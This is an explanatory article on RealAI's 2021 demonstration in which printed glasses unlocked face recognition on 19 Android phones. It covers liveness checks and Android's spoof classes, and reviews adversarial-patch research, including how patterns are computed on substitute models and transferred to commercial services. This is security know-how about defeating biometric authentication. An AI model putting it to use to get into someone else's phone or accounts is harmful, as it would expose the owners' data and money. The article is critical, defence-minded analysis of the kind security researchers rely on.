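# RealAI's 2021 face-unlock attack on smartphones and its RealSafe testing tools

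## What is RealAI, and how does a phone recognise a face?

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is a Beijing company that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems and sells protection against them, in part through a testing platform named RealSafe. In January 2021 it reported that it had used a pair of glasses with a printed pattern to get past face unlock on 19 Android phones. The company had an interest in this result because it sells protection against such attacks.

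### The company and its people

RealAI was founded in July 2018 out of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) describes the founding with the word 依托, "relying on" the institute, and 投中网's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a report from a Chinese venture-capital news site, has the same wording. The phrase does not establish whether the university owns a share of the company. The chief executive, Tian Tian (田天), worked as a student on Bayesian deep learning, a branch of machine learning that measures how uncertain a model's answers are.

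Zhu Jun's (朱军) role is less clear. Zhu is a Tsinghua professor of computer science who works on Bayesian methods and adversarial learning. Baidu Baike's *朱軍*, an entry in a user-edited encyclopedia, lists Zhu as chief scientist at RealAI under 曾任, "formerly served as". The "formerly" is doubtful, because the same list includes a post at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that the entry elsewhere describes as current. Zhu's own biography, *Jun Zhu*, covers the Tsinghua chair, several years at Carnegie Mellon University and many awards, but does not mention RealAI.

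The link through the university is firmer. Tsinghua University's *ZHU Jun* lists Zhu as director of the basic theory centre at the institute from which RealAI grew. The first paper in the encyclopedia's list of Zhu's main papers has as its first author a Tian Tian, very likely RealAI's chief executive. A later speaker's profile from Tsinghua University (2026) lists Zhu as associate dean of the university's AI college. There is therefore some support, though thin, for describing Zhu as RealAI's chief scientist at some time. Calling Zhu a co-founder or a shareholder would require a company filing or a statement from RealAI.

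RealAI calls its aim "third-generation AI", which its recruitment notice describes as secure, trustworthy, reliable and extensible. The term comes from an account of the field in which the first generation of AI followed rules written by people, the second learns from data, and the third would combine both approaches, making it harder to fool and easier to explain.

### What RealAI sells

Most of RealAI's business today is detecting fakes. *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* (京报网, 2026), for which a Beijing Daily reporter visited the company, describes the customers. Banks and government offices use the service to catch synthetic faces when they verify identities, and internet regulators use it to check whether AI made a piece of content. RealAI also builds software agents that help the police with casework.

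The company also works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to a short Beijing Youth Daily profile, *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), RealAI has built a "red-team" model that attacks the leading models on the market to expose their faults. It then sells guardrails, which are added controls that keep a model's output within set rules. For individual users, it offers RealBelieve, a browser plug-in that warns of AI-generated content as they browse. TMTPost's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* covered its beta release. Tian said then that the company had over 100 clients, while the recruitment notice of May 2025 gives the number as several hundred, including ministries and large state-owned enterprises. Both figures are the company's own.

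Tian explained how the detector works in an article for the People's Daily, which the Beijing Daily (北京日报) reposted as *破解AI换脸把戏，他们用AI“见招拆招”* (2026). Earlier detectors worked well on forgery methods included in their training but badly on new ones. An ordinary neural network has fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and gives one answer per image. RealAI's detector is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a range of possible values with probabilities attached. The software draws several sets of weights, runs the same sample through each resulting network and compares the results. Agreement indicates good evidence, while widely varying results may mean that the sample came from an unknown generator, was heavily reworked or mixes human and machine work. The team trained the model to return "uncertain" in such cases and then concentrated further training on them.

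With this method, Tian wrote, the detector still catches more than 80% of synthetic material made by new techniques, so up to one fake in five could get through. Tian, the chief executive, did not describe the test behind this figure. Tian also wrote that the error rate is under effective control but gave no number, and that number matters a great deal to a bank. If one face in a thousand is fake and the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, it would stop about twelve honest customers for every fake it caught.

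In July 2026 RealAI announced two funding rounds, B1 and B2, which together raised "several hundred million yuan" (数亿元). The investors include Xinglian Capital (星连资本), a digital trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group, Zhuoyuan Asia (卓源亚洲), Zhuoyuan Capital (卓源资本), Fudi Venture Capital (福迪创投) and a Tsinghua alumni seed fund. RealAI says it will use the money to keep developing and deploying secure and trustworthy large-model systems, so that large models can enter critical business operations at scale. 可杨 (2026) reported this for the National Business Daily in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*, in almost the same words that 投中网 printed later that day. Both probably worked from one company announcement, so they count as a single source. Neither report gives an exact sum, a split between the rounds or a valuation.

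### From camera image to unlocked phone

Face unlock is a form of face verification, which means deciding whether two face images show the same person. The owner supplies the first image when setting up the phone, and the camera takes the second each time somebody tries to unlock it. Verification is easier than searching a database for an unknown face, because the phone compares the new image with only one person's face.

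The software first finds the face in the camera image, then crops, rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network, the face recognition model, converts the cropped picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is usually a few hundred long. Nobody chooses what the numbers represent, and a number doesn't have to correspond to a facial measurement such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network on very large collections of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

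Next comes the comparison. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. For example, with vectors of only three numbers, if the phone has stored (0.6, 0.8, 0) for its owner and a new picture of the owner gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), the score is 0.96. A stranger whose picture gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48.

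The phone unlocks if the score reaches a threshold set by the manufacturer. With a threshold of 0.7, the owner gets in and the stranger does not. Any threshold will produce some errors, because the owner may score lower than usual in poor light and a brother or sister may score quite high. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. This annoys customers, so manufacturers have a commercial reason not to set it too high. An attacker only needs a picture whose score reaches the threshold, even if it does not reproduce the owner's face.

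A good photograph of the owner gives nearly the same feature vector as the owner, so a high score does not prove that a person is there. Phones therefore add liveness detection, a check that a live person is in front of the camera and not a photo, a screen or a mask. The software may look for blinking or small head movements, or for the glare and fine grid of a display. Some systems flash red, green and blue light at the face and examine how the colours reflect.

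Criminals also try to beat this check. 温婧 (2026), in *新青年创业场｜当AI迅速发展，谁来做那个守门人*, reported that they can fool face recognition systems by playing synthetic video on a high-definition screen. Yang Jinwei (杨金威), who runs fake detection at RealAI, told 京报网 that people had used modified phones to get round the coloured-light check, then broken into several businesses' face recognition systems with face swaps. He added that some groups abroad sell such tools as packages, and that a tool that beats one identity-checking system works against every institution that bought that system. These accounts come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, though the attacks are technically unsurprising.

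Before it unlocks, a phone must establish that a live person is in front of the camera and that the face matches the owner's. Liveness detection tests the first condition, and face comparison tests the second. Someone holding up a photograph of the owner has a matching face but fails the liveness check. A stranger wearing something that misleads the face comparison can pass both, because liveness detection looks for photos and screens, and the stranger is a live person.

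### Why one camera gives a phone less to go on

An ordinary camera flattens the world. In the simplest model of a lens, a point that lies $X$ to the side, $Y$ up and $Z$ away lands on the image at

$$\left( \frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z} \right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Double $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together and the point lands in exactly the same place. The picture thus records the direction of every point on a face and loses its distance, which is why a flat print can give the same image as a solid head. A phone with a single front camera has to guess at depth from shading, focus and movement, and a good enough video can imitate all of these.

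A depth sensor measures the distance $Z$. One type, structured light, projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and photographs it with an infrared camera a short way to the side. The dots shift in proportion to $b/Z$, where $b$ is the gap between projector and camera, so near surfaces shift them more than far ones. Another type, time of flight, measures how long infrared light takes to return. If the tip of the nose is two centimetres closer than the cheek, its reflection arrives about 0.13 billionths of a second sooner. Both types give the phone a relief map of what is in front of it, in which a photograph or a screen looks flat.

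Whether a depth map helps against a printed pattern worn by a live person depends on how the phone uses it. If the phone uses depth only for the liveness check and compares faces on the ordinary colour picture, the wearer passes the liveness check and can still attack the comparison. The attack becomes much harder when the comparison also uses the depth map or the infrared image, because ink changes a surface's colour but not its shape, and many coloured inks nearly disappear in infrared. However, this kind of sensor adds to a phone's cost and takes up space, and many phones don't have one.

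### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In RealAI's exhibition room, a reporter from 京报网 saw clothing with a special pattern that makes person-detection software miss the wearer in security footage, though a human guard would still see them. Unlike a face swap, which works by looking like the victim, an adversarial example need not look like anything in particular to a person, because it exploits the way the model turns pixels into numbers.

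An attacker may want to use either impersonation or dodging against face recognition. Impersonation means being recognised as a chosen other person. Unlocking someone else's phone always requires it, because the software must match the attacker's face to the owner's. The attacker has to raise the similarity to the owner's stored vector from something like 0.48 to above the threshold. Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, as when a man banned from a shop walks past its camera without setting off an alarm. For that, the similarity to his own stored picture only has to fall below the threshold. Dodging is usually easier because any wrong answer will do, whereas impersonation requires a particular one.

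Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings. For instance, someone who downloads an open-source face recognition model can read all its weights and calculate how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, recalculates, and repeats to raise it further.

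In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the system being attacked. A person holding a stranger's locked phone is in this position. The phone either unlocks or stays locked, and it shows no score to indicate how close an attempt came. After a few failures it requires the passcode, so the attacker cannot learn the right pattern by trial and error on the phone itself.

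## What did the 2021 glasses test do, and how much does it show?

RealAI prepared its attack beforehand to avoid having to guess at a locked phone. Its team started with a photo of the phone's owner and used an algorithm to produce a pattern for the area around the eyes. They printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it to a glasses frame. A tester then put on the glasses and looked at the phone.

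### The test as reported

The fullest dated account of the test is a short news item of 28 January 2021, *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021). It reported that the team tried to unlock an iPhone 11 and 19 Android phones from China's five largest brands. The Android phones ranged from cheap models to flagships, and one had come out the month before. All 19 unlocked within 15 minutes, but the iPhone stayed locked.

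According to BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, the team needed only a printer, a sheet of A4 paper and a frame, and had enrolled the same face on every phone. This is a less reliable source, a republished summary on a site for programmers.

The team also got past the face checks of about a dozen apps, including government and financial ones, and in one case opened a bank account online in the owner's name. This is a separate result from face unlock, because a bank that opens accounts remotely normally runs its own face comparison, or a supplier's, and uses the phone only as a camera. The bank account is potentially the most serious result, because a criminal who can do this doesn't need to steal the victim's phone. It is also the least documented. Kang names no app or bank and does not say how many apps the team tried,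 so the success rate is unknown. It is also unclear whether the bank asked for anything besides a face, such as an identity card or a texted code.

RealAI suggested that face recognition apps add a module that checks for adversarial examples during authentication. It also said the core algorithm is hard to develop, but warned that attacks would become much easier if a malicious hacker released it as open source.

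### What the reports leave out

Neither account cites a technical report, and both probably go back to what RealAI told the press. They do not give the number of people who wore the glasses or the number whose faces the team imitated. If the team did enrol one face on all the phones, the test covered 19 phones but only one victim, and a tester who happened to look like that victim would have had an advantage on every phone. Neither account mentions the obvious control, which is for the same tester to try each phone in plain glasses. The phones may also have been less varied than their brands suggest, since different manufacturers can buy face recognition software from the same supplier.

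The number of tries matters just as much. Suppose that each try has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, and that the tester gets $n$ tries per phone. The chance of opening all 19 is then

$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^{19}$$

For an even chance of opening all 19 phones, each try needs about a 67% chance of success if the attacker gets three tries per phone, but only 15% with twenty tries. A thief has only a few tries, but a tester who set up the phone knows the passcode and can start again as often as needed. Opening all 19 phones could therefore be the result of a very reliable attack or a rather unreliable one.

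The 15-minute figure is ambiguous too. It could be the total for the whole series, an average of about 47 seconds per phone including picking it up and putting it down, or it could be the longest time any one phone took. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the time the team spent computing and printing the pattern. A thief could do that part at home, so it matters less than the number of tries at the phone.

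The accounts also omit the names of the phone models, any replies from the manufacturers and the source of the photo. The source matters because a posed portrait is much better material for the attack than a picture from social media. Without the model names, nobody can tell whether any of the Android phones had a depth sensor. Fooling a phone with one would be a far more serious finding than fooling a cheap phone with a single camera. The iPhone 11 does measure depth, which may be why it resisted, but its software also differs from that of the other phones, and a result from one iPhone can't show which difference was responsible.

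### A computed pattern or a picture of the owner's eyes?

The accounts disagree about what was on the paper. Kang describes an "interference pattern" generated by an algorithm, and the BestHub summary also describes a computed pattern. A second BestHub summary, *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, describes the researchers printing the target's face, "especially the eye region", and placing it on the glasses. It doesn't mention a computed pattern.

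If the second version is right, the test was a photo attack using part of a photo. It would still show that the phones were insecure, since a stranger wearing a cut-out of the owner's eyes shouldn't be able to unlock them. But anyone could do this with a printed photo and scissors, so the warning about releasing the algorithm would be pointless. The test would also be poor evidence for adversarial examples. The remedy would be better detection of printed paper, which a module built to find computed patterns might not provide.

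The computed pattern and the plain photo may be two descriptions of the same object. A pattern that an algorithm has adjusted to match the owner's features in a face recognition model can also look like the owner's eyes, so a reporter might take it for a plain photo. To test whether the algorithm mattered, the same tester could wear an unaltered print of the owner's eyes on the same frame and try the same phones. If that print unlocked nearly as many of them, the algorithm contributed little. The computed pattern is somewhat more likely, because Kang's is the only one of the three accounts with a clear date and a named reporter.

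### Many phones open to an ordinary photo

The glasses are less impressive because many Android phones fail to resist simpler attacks. In January 2019, two years before RealAI's announcement, the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond held printed photos up to 110 phones. Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* reports that 42 of them (38%) unlocked. These included Huawei and Xiaomi models, while those from Apple and OnePlus resisted. Some of the photos were not ideal for the test because they came from social media and security cameras.

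Later tests gave worse results. *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, an early press release from the British consumer group Which?, reported that 19 of 48 phones had failed its lab tests. In a later Which? article, *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, Speight reported that a printed photo had fooled 133 of the 208 phones tested since October 2022, or 64%. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. The article's list of phones was correct as of March 2026. The OECD's AI incident monitor added an entry, *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), in mid-April.

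The Dutch association also found a rise. According to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), a photo opened 92 of the 133 phones it had tested since June 2023 that were still on sale, or 69%, compared with 43% three years earlier. The phones that failed included the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra. These groups choose which phones to test, so their percentages are not estimates for all phones in use. Still, two separate programmes found that a photo opened most of the phones they tested.

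Some phones with ordinary cameras do resist. Speight names Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10, which compare flat pictures but use more advanced machine learning, and reports that Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed where the S25 had failed. Manufacturers of phones that failed mostly replied that face unlock is meant for convenience. Honor acknowledged that photos, videos or silicone masks can trick such systems, and Motorola pointed out that its phones require a code after a restart or four hours without use. These replies came five years after RealAI's test and concern a different attack, but they show how manufacturers defend face unlock.

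Of the photo tests, one by the security company IOActive used phones closest in age to RealAI's. In *Facial Recognition Research*, Gonzalez and Moles (2022) tested a Samsung Galaxy S10+, a OnePlus 7 Pro, a Vivo V15 Pro, a Xiaomi Mi 9 and a Nokia 9 PureView. All five ran Android 10 and used a single front camera for face unlock. Five people enrolled their faces. The testers photographed them at eye level, in the same light and at about the same distance as during enrolment, then retouched the pictures to improve the skin colour and the impression of depth. They tried showing the phones the photos on a screen, cut-out paper masks lit with a warm desk lamp, and solid masks built from photographs. Each phone unlocked for a photo or mask of at least one of the five people.

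All five phones unlocked for at least one person, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Gonzalez and Moles normally allowed 20 attempts for each person on each phone. They graded the photo results as reliable, occasional or no unlocking, so the count can include phones that opened only occasionally. They also covered parts of the faces and masks with cloth and paper to find out how few features a phone needs. Those tests are directly relevant to glasses, which cover only the eye region, but their paper doesn't include the results.

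### What Android requires of face unlock

Google's rules for Android measure resistance to such tricks by the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts in which a phone accepts a copy of its owner's face. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* tells testers to enrol at least ten different people and make at least ten attempts on each:

$$\text{SAR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{E} S_i}{U \times E} \times 100\%$$

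Here $E$ is the number of enrolled faces, $U$ is the number of attempts on each, and $S_i$ is the number of those attempts that succeeded for face $i$. The testers first vary the angle, the light and the type of copy to look for the phone's weakest point, then take their measurements there. The result helps place the phone's face unlock in one of three classes.

| Class | Overall spoof acceptance rate | What the face can unlock | When the phone falls back on a PIN or similar |
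|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 0–7% | The screen and apps, including the keys that protect an app's data | After 72 hours at most |
| 2 (weak) | 7–20% | The screen and apps, but not those keys | After 24 hours at most, and after 4 idle hours or 3 wrong attempts |
| 1 (convenience) | 20–30% | The screen only | As for Class 2 |

The thresholds help explain how so many approved phones can fail a consumer group's test. At a rate of 30%, which Class 1 allows, a thief with three independent tries gets in 66% of the time. Android didn't require this measurement for Class 1 until version 13, released in 2022, so some of the phones RealAI opened in 2021 may never have needed to pass it.

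The classes also limit the damage. Someone who opens a Class 1 phone with a photo can read messages, look through photos and send email, and access to email is often enough to reset passwords for other accounts. But they cannot use the same face unlock to approve a payment in a banking app, because Android does not let apps use Class 1 face unlock. This protection does not cover apps that take their own picture and compare faces themselves, as the apps in RealAI's test may have done.

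Android's test protocol does not cover printed glasses. According to Android's description, it deals mainly with facsimiles of the owner's face and excludes other attacks, such as LEDs or special patterns. The description also states that nobody had yet shown these attacks to work against face unlock that measures depth, but that nothing in principle rules them out, and that Google would revise the protocol if someone showed they worked. A phone could therefore earn the top class without being tested against a pattern like RealAI's.

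### What glasses can add to a photo

The glasses give a thief no useful advantage on a phone that unlocks with a photo of its owner. Both attacks start from such a photo, and holding it up is easier. The glasses matter for phones that reject the photo, but the reports do not show how many of the 19 phones would have rejected it.

Based on a rough estimate from the photo tests, the glasses probably opened some phones that an ordinary photo would not have. Even at the 72% failure rate that Which? found in its worst year, the chance that a photo would open 19 phones picked at random is $0.72^{19}$, or about one in 500. At the 2019 Dutch rate, it is practically zero. But consumer groups use a simple print, while IOActive used retouched pictures, masks and many attempts, and got into every phone it tried. Compared with a photo attack prepared that carefully, opening 19 out of 19 is less remarkable.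 RealAI could have compared the glasses with a good photo on the same phones, but neither Kang nor the summaries mention such a comparison.

Glasses may still do better than a photo, because a live, moving person wears them. Gonzalez and Moles examined the OnePlus 7 Pro's software and found that it first checks for a complete, well-lit, front-facing face with open eyes. It then calculates a liveness score and extracts the facial features, which the phone's secure hardware compares with the owner's. The phone unlocks if the faces match and a number called "hackerValue" is below 0.95. A photo may push that number too high, which is less likely with a live wearer.

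The same software logged useful details while evaluating a face. An attacker who bought the same model of phone could perhaps use such details to improve a photo or pattern before trying it on the victim's phone. Gonzalez and Moles had not used the log in their photo tests but planned to try it next.

Having a live wearer is only a limited advantage. A paper mask can also have a live person behind it, and Android's instructions tell testers to cut eye-holes in the mask so that the phone's camera records real blinking. RealAI's print covered the eye region, so the wearer's blinking might not have been visible. The first BestHub summary mentions both a transparent overlay, which would let the eyes show through, and a sheet of A4 paper. Liveness software may also detect the print. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) states that attacks that work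 well on a face recognition model alone are less practical against complete systems, because the anti-spoofing model catches many of them.

Researchers had already used glasses to fool an iPhone's Face ID in 2019, but by a quite different method. Chen, Ma and Ma (2019), working for the Chinese company Tencent, attacked liveness detection in *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*. According to The Next Web's *Researchers break iPhone’s FaceID by putting modified glasses on unconscious people* (2019), their team put glasses with taped lenses on the phone's unconscious owner. The owner's own face supplied the match, so the tape only had to get past the check for open eyes, whereas RealAI's glasses had to make a stranger's face match.

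Later research involving RealAI gives a further reason for caution. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* that most existing physical attacks were either easy to detect or ineffective against commercial systems. The paper, which lists RealAI among Zhu Jun's affiliations, shows that flat patches stand out in depth and infrared images. The researchers instead used 3D-printed pieces shaped to the face, and unlocked two phones. This does not contradict the 2021 result, which may have come entirely from phones with ordinary cameras. But it suggests that the 19 successes out of 19 reflect weak face unlock on those particular phones and are a poor guide to systems with better sensors.

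## How can printed glasses make one face match another?

The idea of putting such an attack on a glasses frame is older than RealAI. In 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, described printed frames that made face recognition software mistake the wearer for a chosen person. The team used glasses partly because people wear them anyway, so bystanders have little reason to be suspicious.

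### The Carnegie Mellon glasses

The frames covered about 6.5% of the picture the software examined. This was a white-box attack, so the researchers could calculate which colours on the frame would push the result towards the chosen person. They looked for a single pattern that worked on many photos of the wearer, because the wearer would not face the camera in exactly the same way each time.

Three of the researchers then wore the glasses indoors, and each tried to pass as two people picked at random. Of the six pairings, two succeeded in every image, two in about 88% of images and two in about 16%. In one of the 88% pairings, the software mistook a 41-year-old man for the actress Milla Jovovich.

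These networks picked the most likely person from a list of 10 or 143, so the wearer only had to resemble the target more than anyone else on the list. A phone instead checks for one owner and requires a minimum score. Success depended heavily on who was imitating whom, and when Sharif and colleagues also required a minimum confidence, the two perfect results held, but the 88% results fell to 75% and 48%, and the 16% results fell to zero.

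The team also fooled Face++, a commercial face recognition service, without access to its underlying model. They sent it altered pictures and used the confidence scores it returned to improve the next ones. This took 25 to 134 queries on average, depending on the pair of faces. But they tried only four pairs and used only digital images. A locked phone also doesn't return scores that an attacker could use this way.

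### RealAI's paper of June 2021

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is the closest published account of RealAI's approach. It came out five months after the company announced its phone test, and like that test, the research used patterns on glasses frames. The team, which included Zhu Jun, came from RealAI, Tsinghua University and Ant Financial, the company behind the payment app Alipay. The paper does not mention the phone test, so the connection is an inference from the company, the date and the glasses.

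The paper covers black-box attacks, which a locked phone requires because the attacker can't inspect its face recognition model. The attacker instead computes the pattern on a substitute model that they can access, then tries it on the target. Transferability is how often a pattern made on one model also works on another.

The calculation starts with a photo of the attacker, $x_s$, and a photo of the target person, $x_t$. A mask $M$ has the value 1 at every pixel inside the outline of the glasses and 0 everywhere else. The substitute model $g$ turns each picture into a feature vector of length 1. For impersonation, the algorithm looks for a picture $x$ that solves

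$$\min_x \ \lVert g(x) - g(x_t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \odot (1-M) = x_s \odot (1-M)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the condition keeps everything outside the glasses the same as in the attacker's photo. Inside the outline, the algorithm can change the pixels to bring the two feature vectors closer together. This kind of altered region is called an adversarial patch.

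The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2s$, where $s$ is their cosine similarity. Reducing the distance is therefore the same as raising the score that a phone compares with its threshold.

Glasses that work on the substitute model can fail on the model the attacker wants to fool, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the substitute model gives the target the vector (1, 0) and the attacker (0.10, 0.995). Their similarity is 0.10, far below a threshold of 0.40. The algorithm adjusts the glasses until the similarity reaches 0.45, and the attacker passes. The other model turns the same picture into different numbers and gives a similarity of only 0.32, so the attacker is rejected even though the glasses raised the similarity there too.

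### Why a pattern works on one model and fails on another

Patterns can transfer between face recognition models because the models have a lot in common. Dong (2021), who co-wrote RealAI's paper, explains in a Tsinghua doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning*, that models with similar structures and training data learn similar boundaries between categories. A picture that crosses a boundary in one model therefore has some chance of crossing it in another.

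The models' boundaries are similar but not identical. An algorithm that works on one substitute model for long enough will find changes that exploit quirks other models don't share. This is overfitting, and it is like a student memorising the answers to one past exam.

Xiao and colleagues found two signs of it. First, success on an unseen model rose from 37% to 50% when the algorithm started from the target's face inside the glasses area instead of the attacker's, although both versions fooled the substitute every time. Second, when they let the algorithm change the pixels more, success on unseen models rose and then fell, even though the extra freedom should have made the attack stronger.

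To fix this, the researchers restricted what the algorithm could draw. They used a generative model that had learned from many photographs to produce realistic faces. Such a model turns a list of numbers into a picture, and changing the numbers changes features such as eye colour or eyebrow thickness. The algorithm now adjusted these numbers instead of individual pixels and kept only the part of the generated face inside the glasses outline, so the pattern had to consist of face-like features. Every face recognition model has to respond to such features, whereas a meaningless speckle may affect only one model.

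A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers repeated the attack with a generator of the same design trained on pictures of cars. Its patterns fooled the substitute model 98.5% of the time but succeeded on only about 10% of pairs on two other models. With the face generator, the success rates on those two models were 58% and 46%. Restricting the algorithm was therefore not enough unless it was restricted to faces.

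### Results on photographs

The main tests used digital pictures, not people wearing printed glasses. The researchers took 400 pairs of different people from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photos, and computed the patterns on ArcFace, an open model. They then sent the pictures to Face++ and to Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service. For comparison, they also pasted the target's own eye region into the glasses area without computing a pattern.

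| What filled the glasses area | Impersonation on Face++ | Impersonation on Aliyun |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own features, pasted in | 24% | 9% |
| Computed pattern, starting from the attacker's face | 19% | 6.5% |
| Computed pattern, starting from the target's face | 25% | 7.5% |
| Pattern from the face generator | 34% | 17% |

Without the face generator, the computed patterns did no better overall than a cut-out of the target's face. If RealAI used the generator for its phone test, the face-like features in its patterns could explain why the accounts disagree about what was on the glasses. The algorithm would still have mattered, since its success rate on Aliyun was nearly double that of the cut-out.

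Results also varied with the photo collection and the substitute model. On a second collection of lower-quality photos, the generator's patterns succeeded on 21% of pairs against Face++ and 10% against Aliyun. Patterns computed on a different substitute model, FaceNet, succeeded on only 12.5% and 6% of the high-quality pairs, respectively. An attacker who picks a poor substitute may therefore do worse than one who simply cuts out part of a photo.

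Dodging was much easier. The generator's patterns stopped Face++ from recognising 80% of people and Aliyun from recognising 99%. Aliyun was easier to dodge than Face++ but harder to fool by impersonation. This is probably because Aliyun required a higher score for a match, though the paper does not give the score either service used.

### The trial with real glasses

Xiao and colleagues also printed some of the patterns. One volunteer wore a different frame for each of three target people, a man and two women from the celebrity photos. The researchers filmed the volunteer from the front, picked 100 video frames at random for each target and measured the similarity on two models they had not used to compute the patterns.

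With the generator's patterns, the average similarity to the three targets was 0.27, 0.21 and 0.12 on one model and 0.23, 0.25 and 0.33 on the other. These scores were higher than those of the older computed patterns in five of the six comparisons, so the face generator's advantage mostly held after the patterns were printed and filmed.

The trial, with one wearer and three targets, is a small demonstration that the method can work outside a computer. It does not show that the glasses could unlock anything, because the researchers measured only similarity, without a phone or a liveness check, and did not report how many frames would have passed a threshold. They also gave no scores for the volunteer without the glasses, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

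### Why 19 out of 19 is so much higher

The paper found a 34% chance of success on Face++. If each of RealAI's 19 phones had independently had the same chance of being opened, the probability of opening them all would have been $0.3425^{19}$, or about one in 700 million. So either the phones differed from the commercial services in some important way, or the 19 results were not independent.

Looser thresholds are one possible reason, since manufacturers prefer not to reject owners. In the invented example above, the second model gave a similarity of 0.32, which fails at a threshold of 0.40 but passes at 0.30. The difference between Face++ and Aliyun also suggests that the same patterns can work much better or worse depending on where a company sets its threshold.

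Repeated attempts could also have helped. Sharif and colleagues pointed out that success in one image out of six may be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts. But attempts with the same glasses are not independent. In RealAI's filmed trial, the reported spread of the scores across video frames was only about 0.01 to 0.03. Someone whose score is well below the threshold could therefore look at the phone many times without unlocking it, unless a change of angle or light affects the score more than it did in that trial.

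The third possibility is that RealAI used a favourable pair of faces. The Carnegie Mellon results ranged from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target, and the wearers hadn't chosen their targets. If RealAI tried several combinations first and tested the phones with the best one, a high success rate would be much less surprising.

Nobody has published a test of any of these explanations on the 19 phones. A favourable pairing of wearer and owner is probably the most important, if the phones did all store the same face. Choosing wearers and owners at random would test this, and counting the attempts on each phone would show how much repeated tries contributed. Only the manufacturers could easily supply the thresholds.

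### Later tests on real devices

Few researchers have tested such attacks on complete products. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers published since 2016. It cites 26 works in which researchers photographed the wearer under controlled conditions and fed the picture to a model or an online service, but only four that tested whole systems such as phones and payment apps. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) also calls transfer to the real world challenging, and notes that recent attacks often need special equipment or a separate calculation for each person.

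In 2023, Yang and colleagues, RealAI's partners at Tsinghua, unlocked two phones with 3D-printed pieces and also attacked two door-entry systems that use several sensors. Their method is related to the 2021 face generator. The algorithm adjusted a short list of numbers that describe the shape and colouring of a realistic face, rather than moving thousands of points on a 3D surface separately. This again made the attack work better on models it had not been developed against.

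*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), one of two newer studies on evasion, describes a patch computed from a model's output scores alone, without access to its weights. It reports that a printed copy worked when worn.

The other study, *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of success rates on a real product. The team attacked a commercial face recognition camera without access to its inner workings. A person held a smartphone near their mouth to display the pattern. The team computed each pattern on three substitute models at once, since a pattern that fools several known models is more likely to fool an unknown one.

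Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for 125 trials per method. The two versions of the new method stopped the camera from recognising the volunteer in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for earlier methods. The researchers noted that the camera still correctly detected people who held up a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, so covering part of the face was not enough to prevent recognition.

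These results are for dodging and came after five more years of research. Impersonation is normally harder, so they make 19 successes out of 19 look more exceptional. They don't contradict that result, though, because the camera's software and settings may have been much stricter than the phones'.

### Getting past the liveness check as well

An attack is much harder when it also has to pass a liveness check. In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Zhou, Zhou, Ling and Lu tested several existing attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures. The attacks fooled the face recognition models in 21% to 44% of cases, but succeeded in only about 1% when the picture also had to pass a liveness model.

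The four researchers then built an attack that works on both models together. Simply combining the two tasks tends to favour whichever produces the larger numbers, so their algorithm rebalances them at every step. It is also designed to make the picture look live in general, without copying a particular live photo. The attack got past both checks in 53% to 59% of cases with one liveness model and 27% to 29% with the other.

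These tests all used digital images that began as photographs of spoofs, such as a print or a screen, which a liveness model should reject even before anyone alters them. A live person in printed glasses starts with an advantage over those images, so the fall to 1% probably overstates how well a liveness check protects against RealAI's kind of attack. On the other hand, a wearer can't change every pixel of the picture, as this algorithm could.

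### Hardening the model

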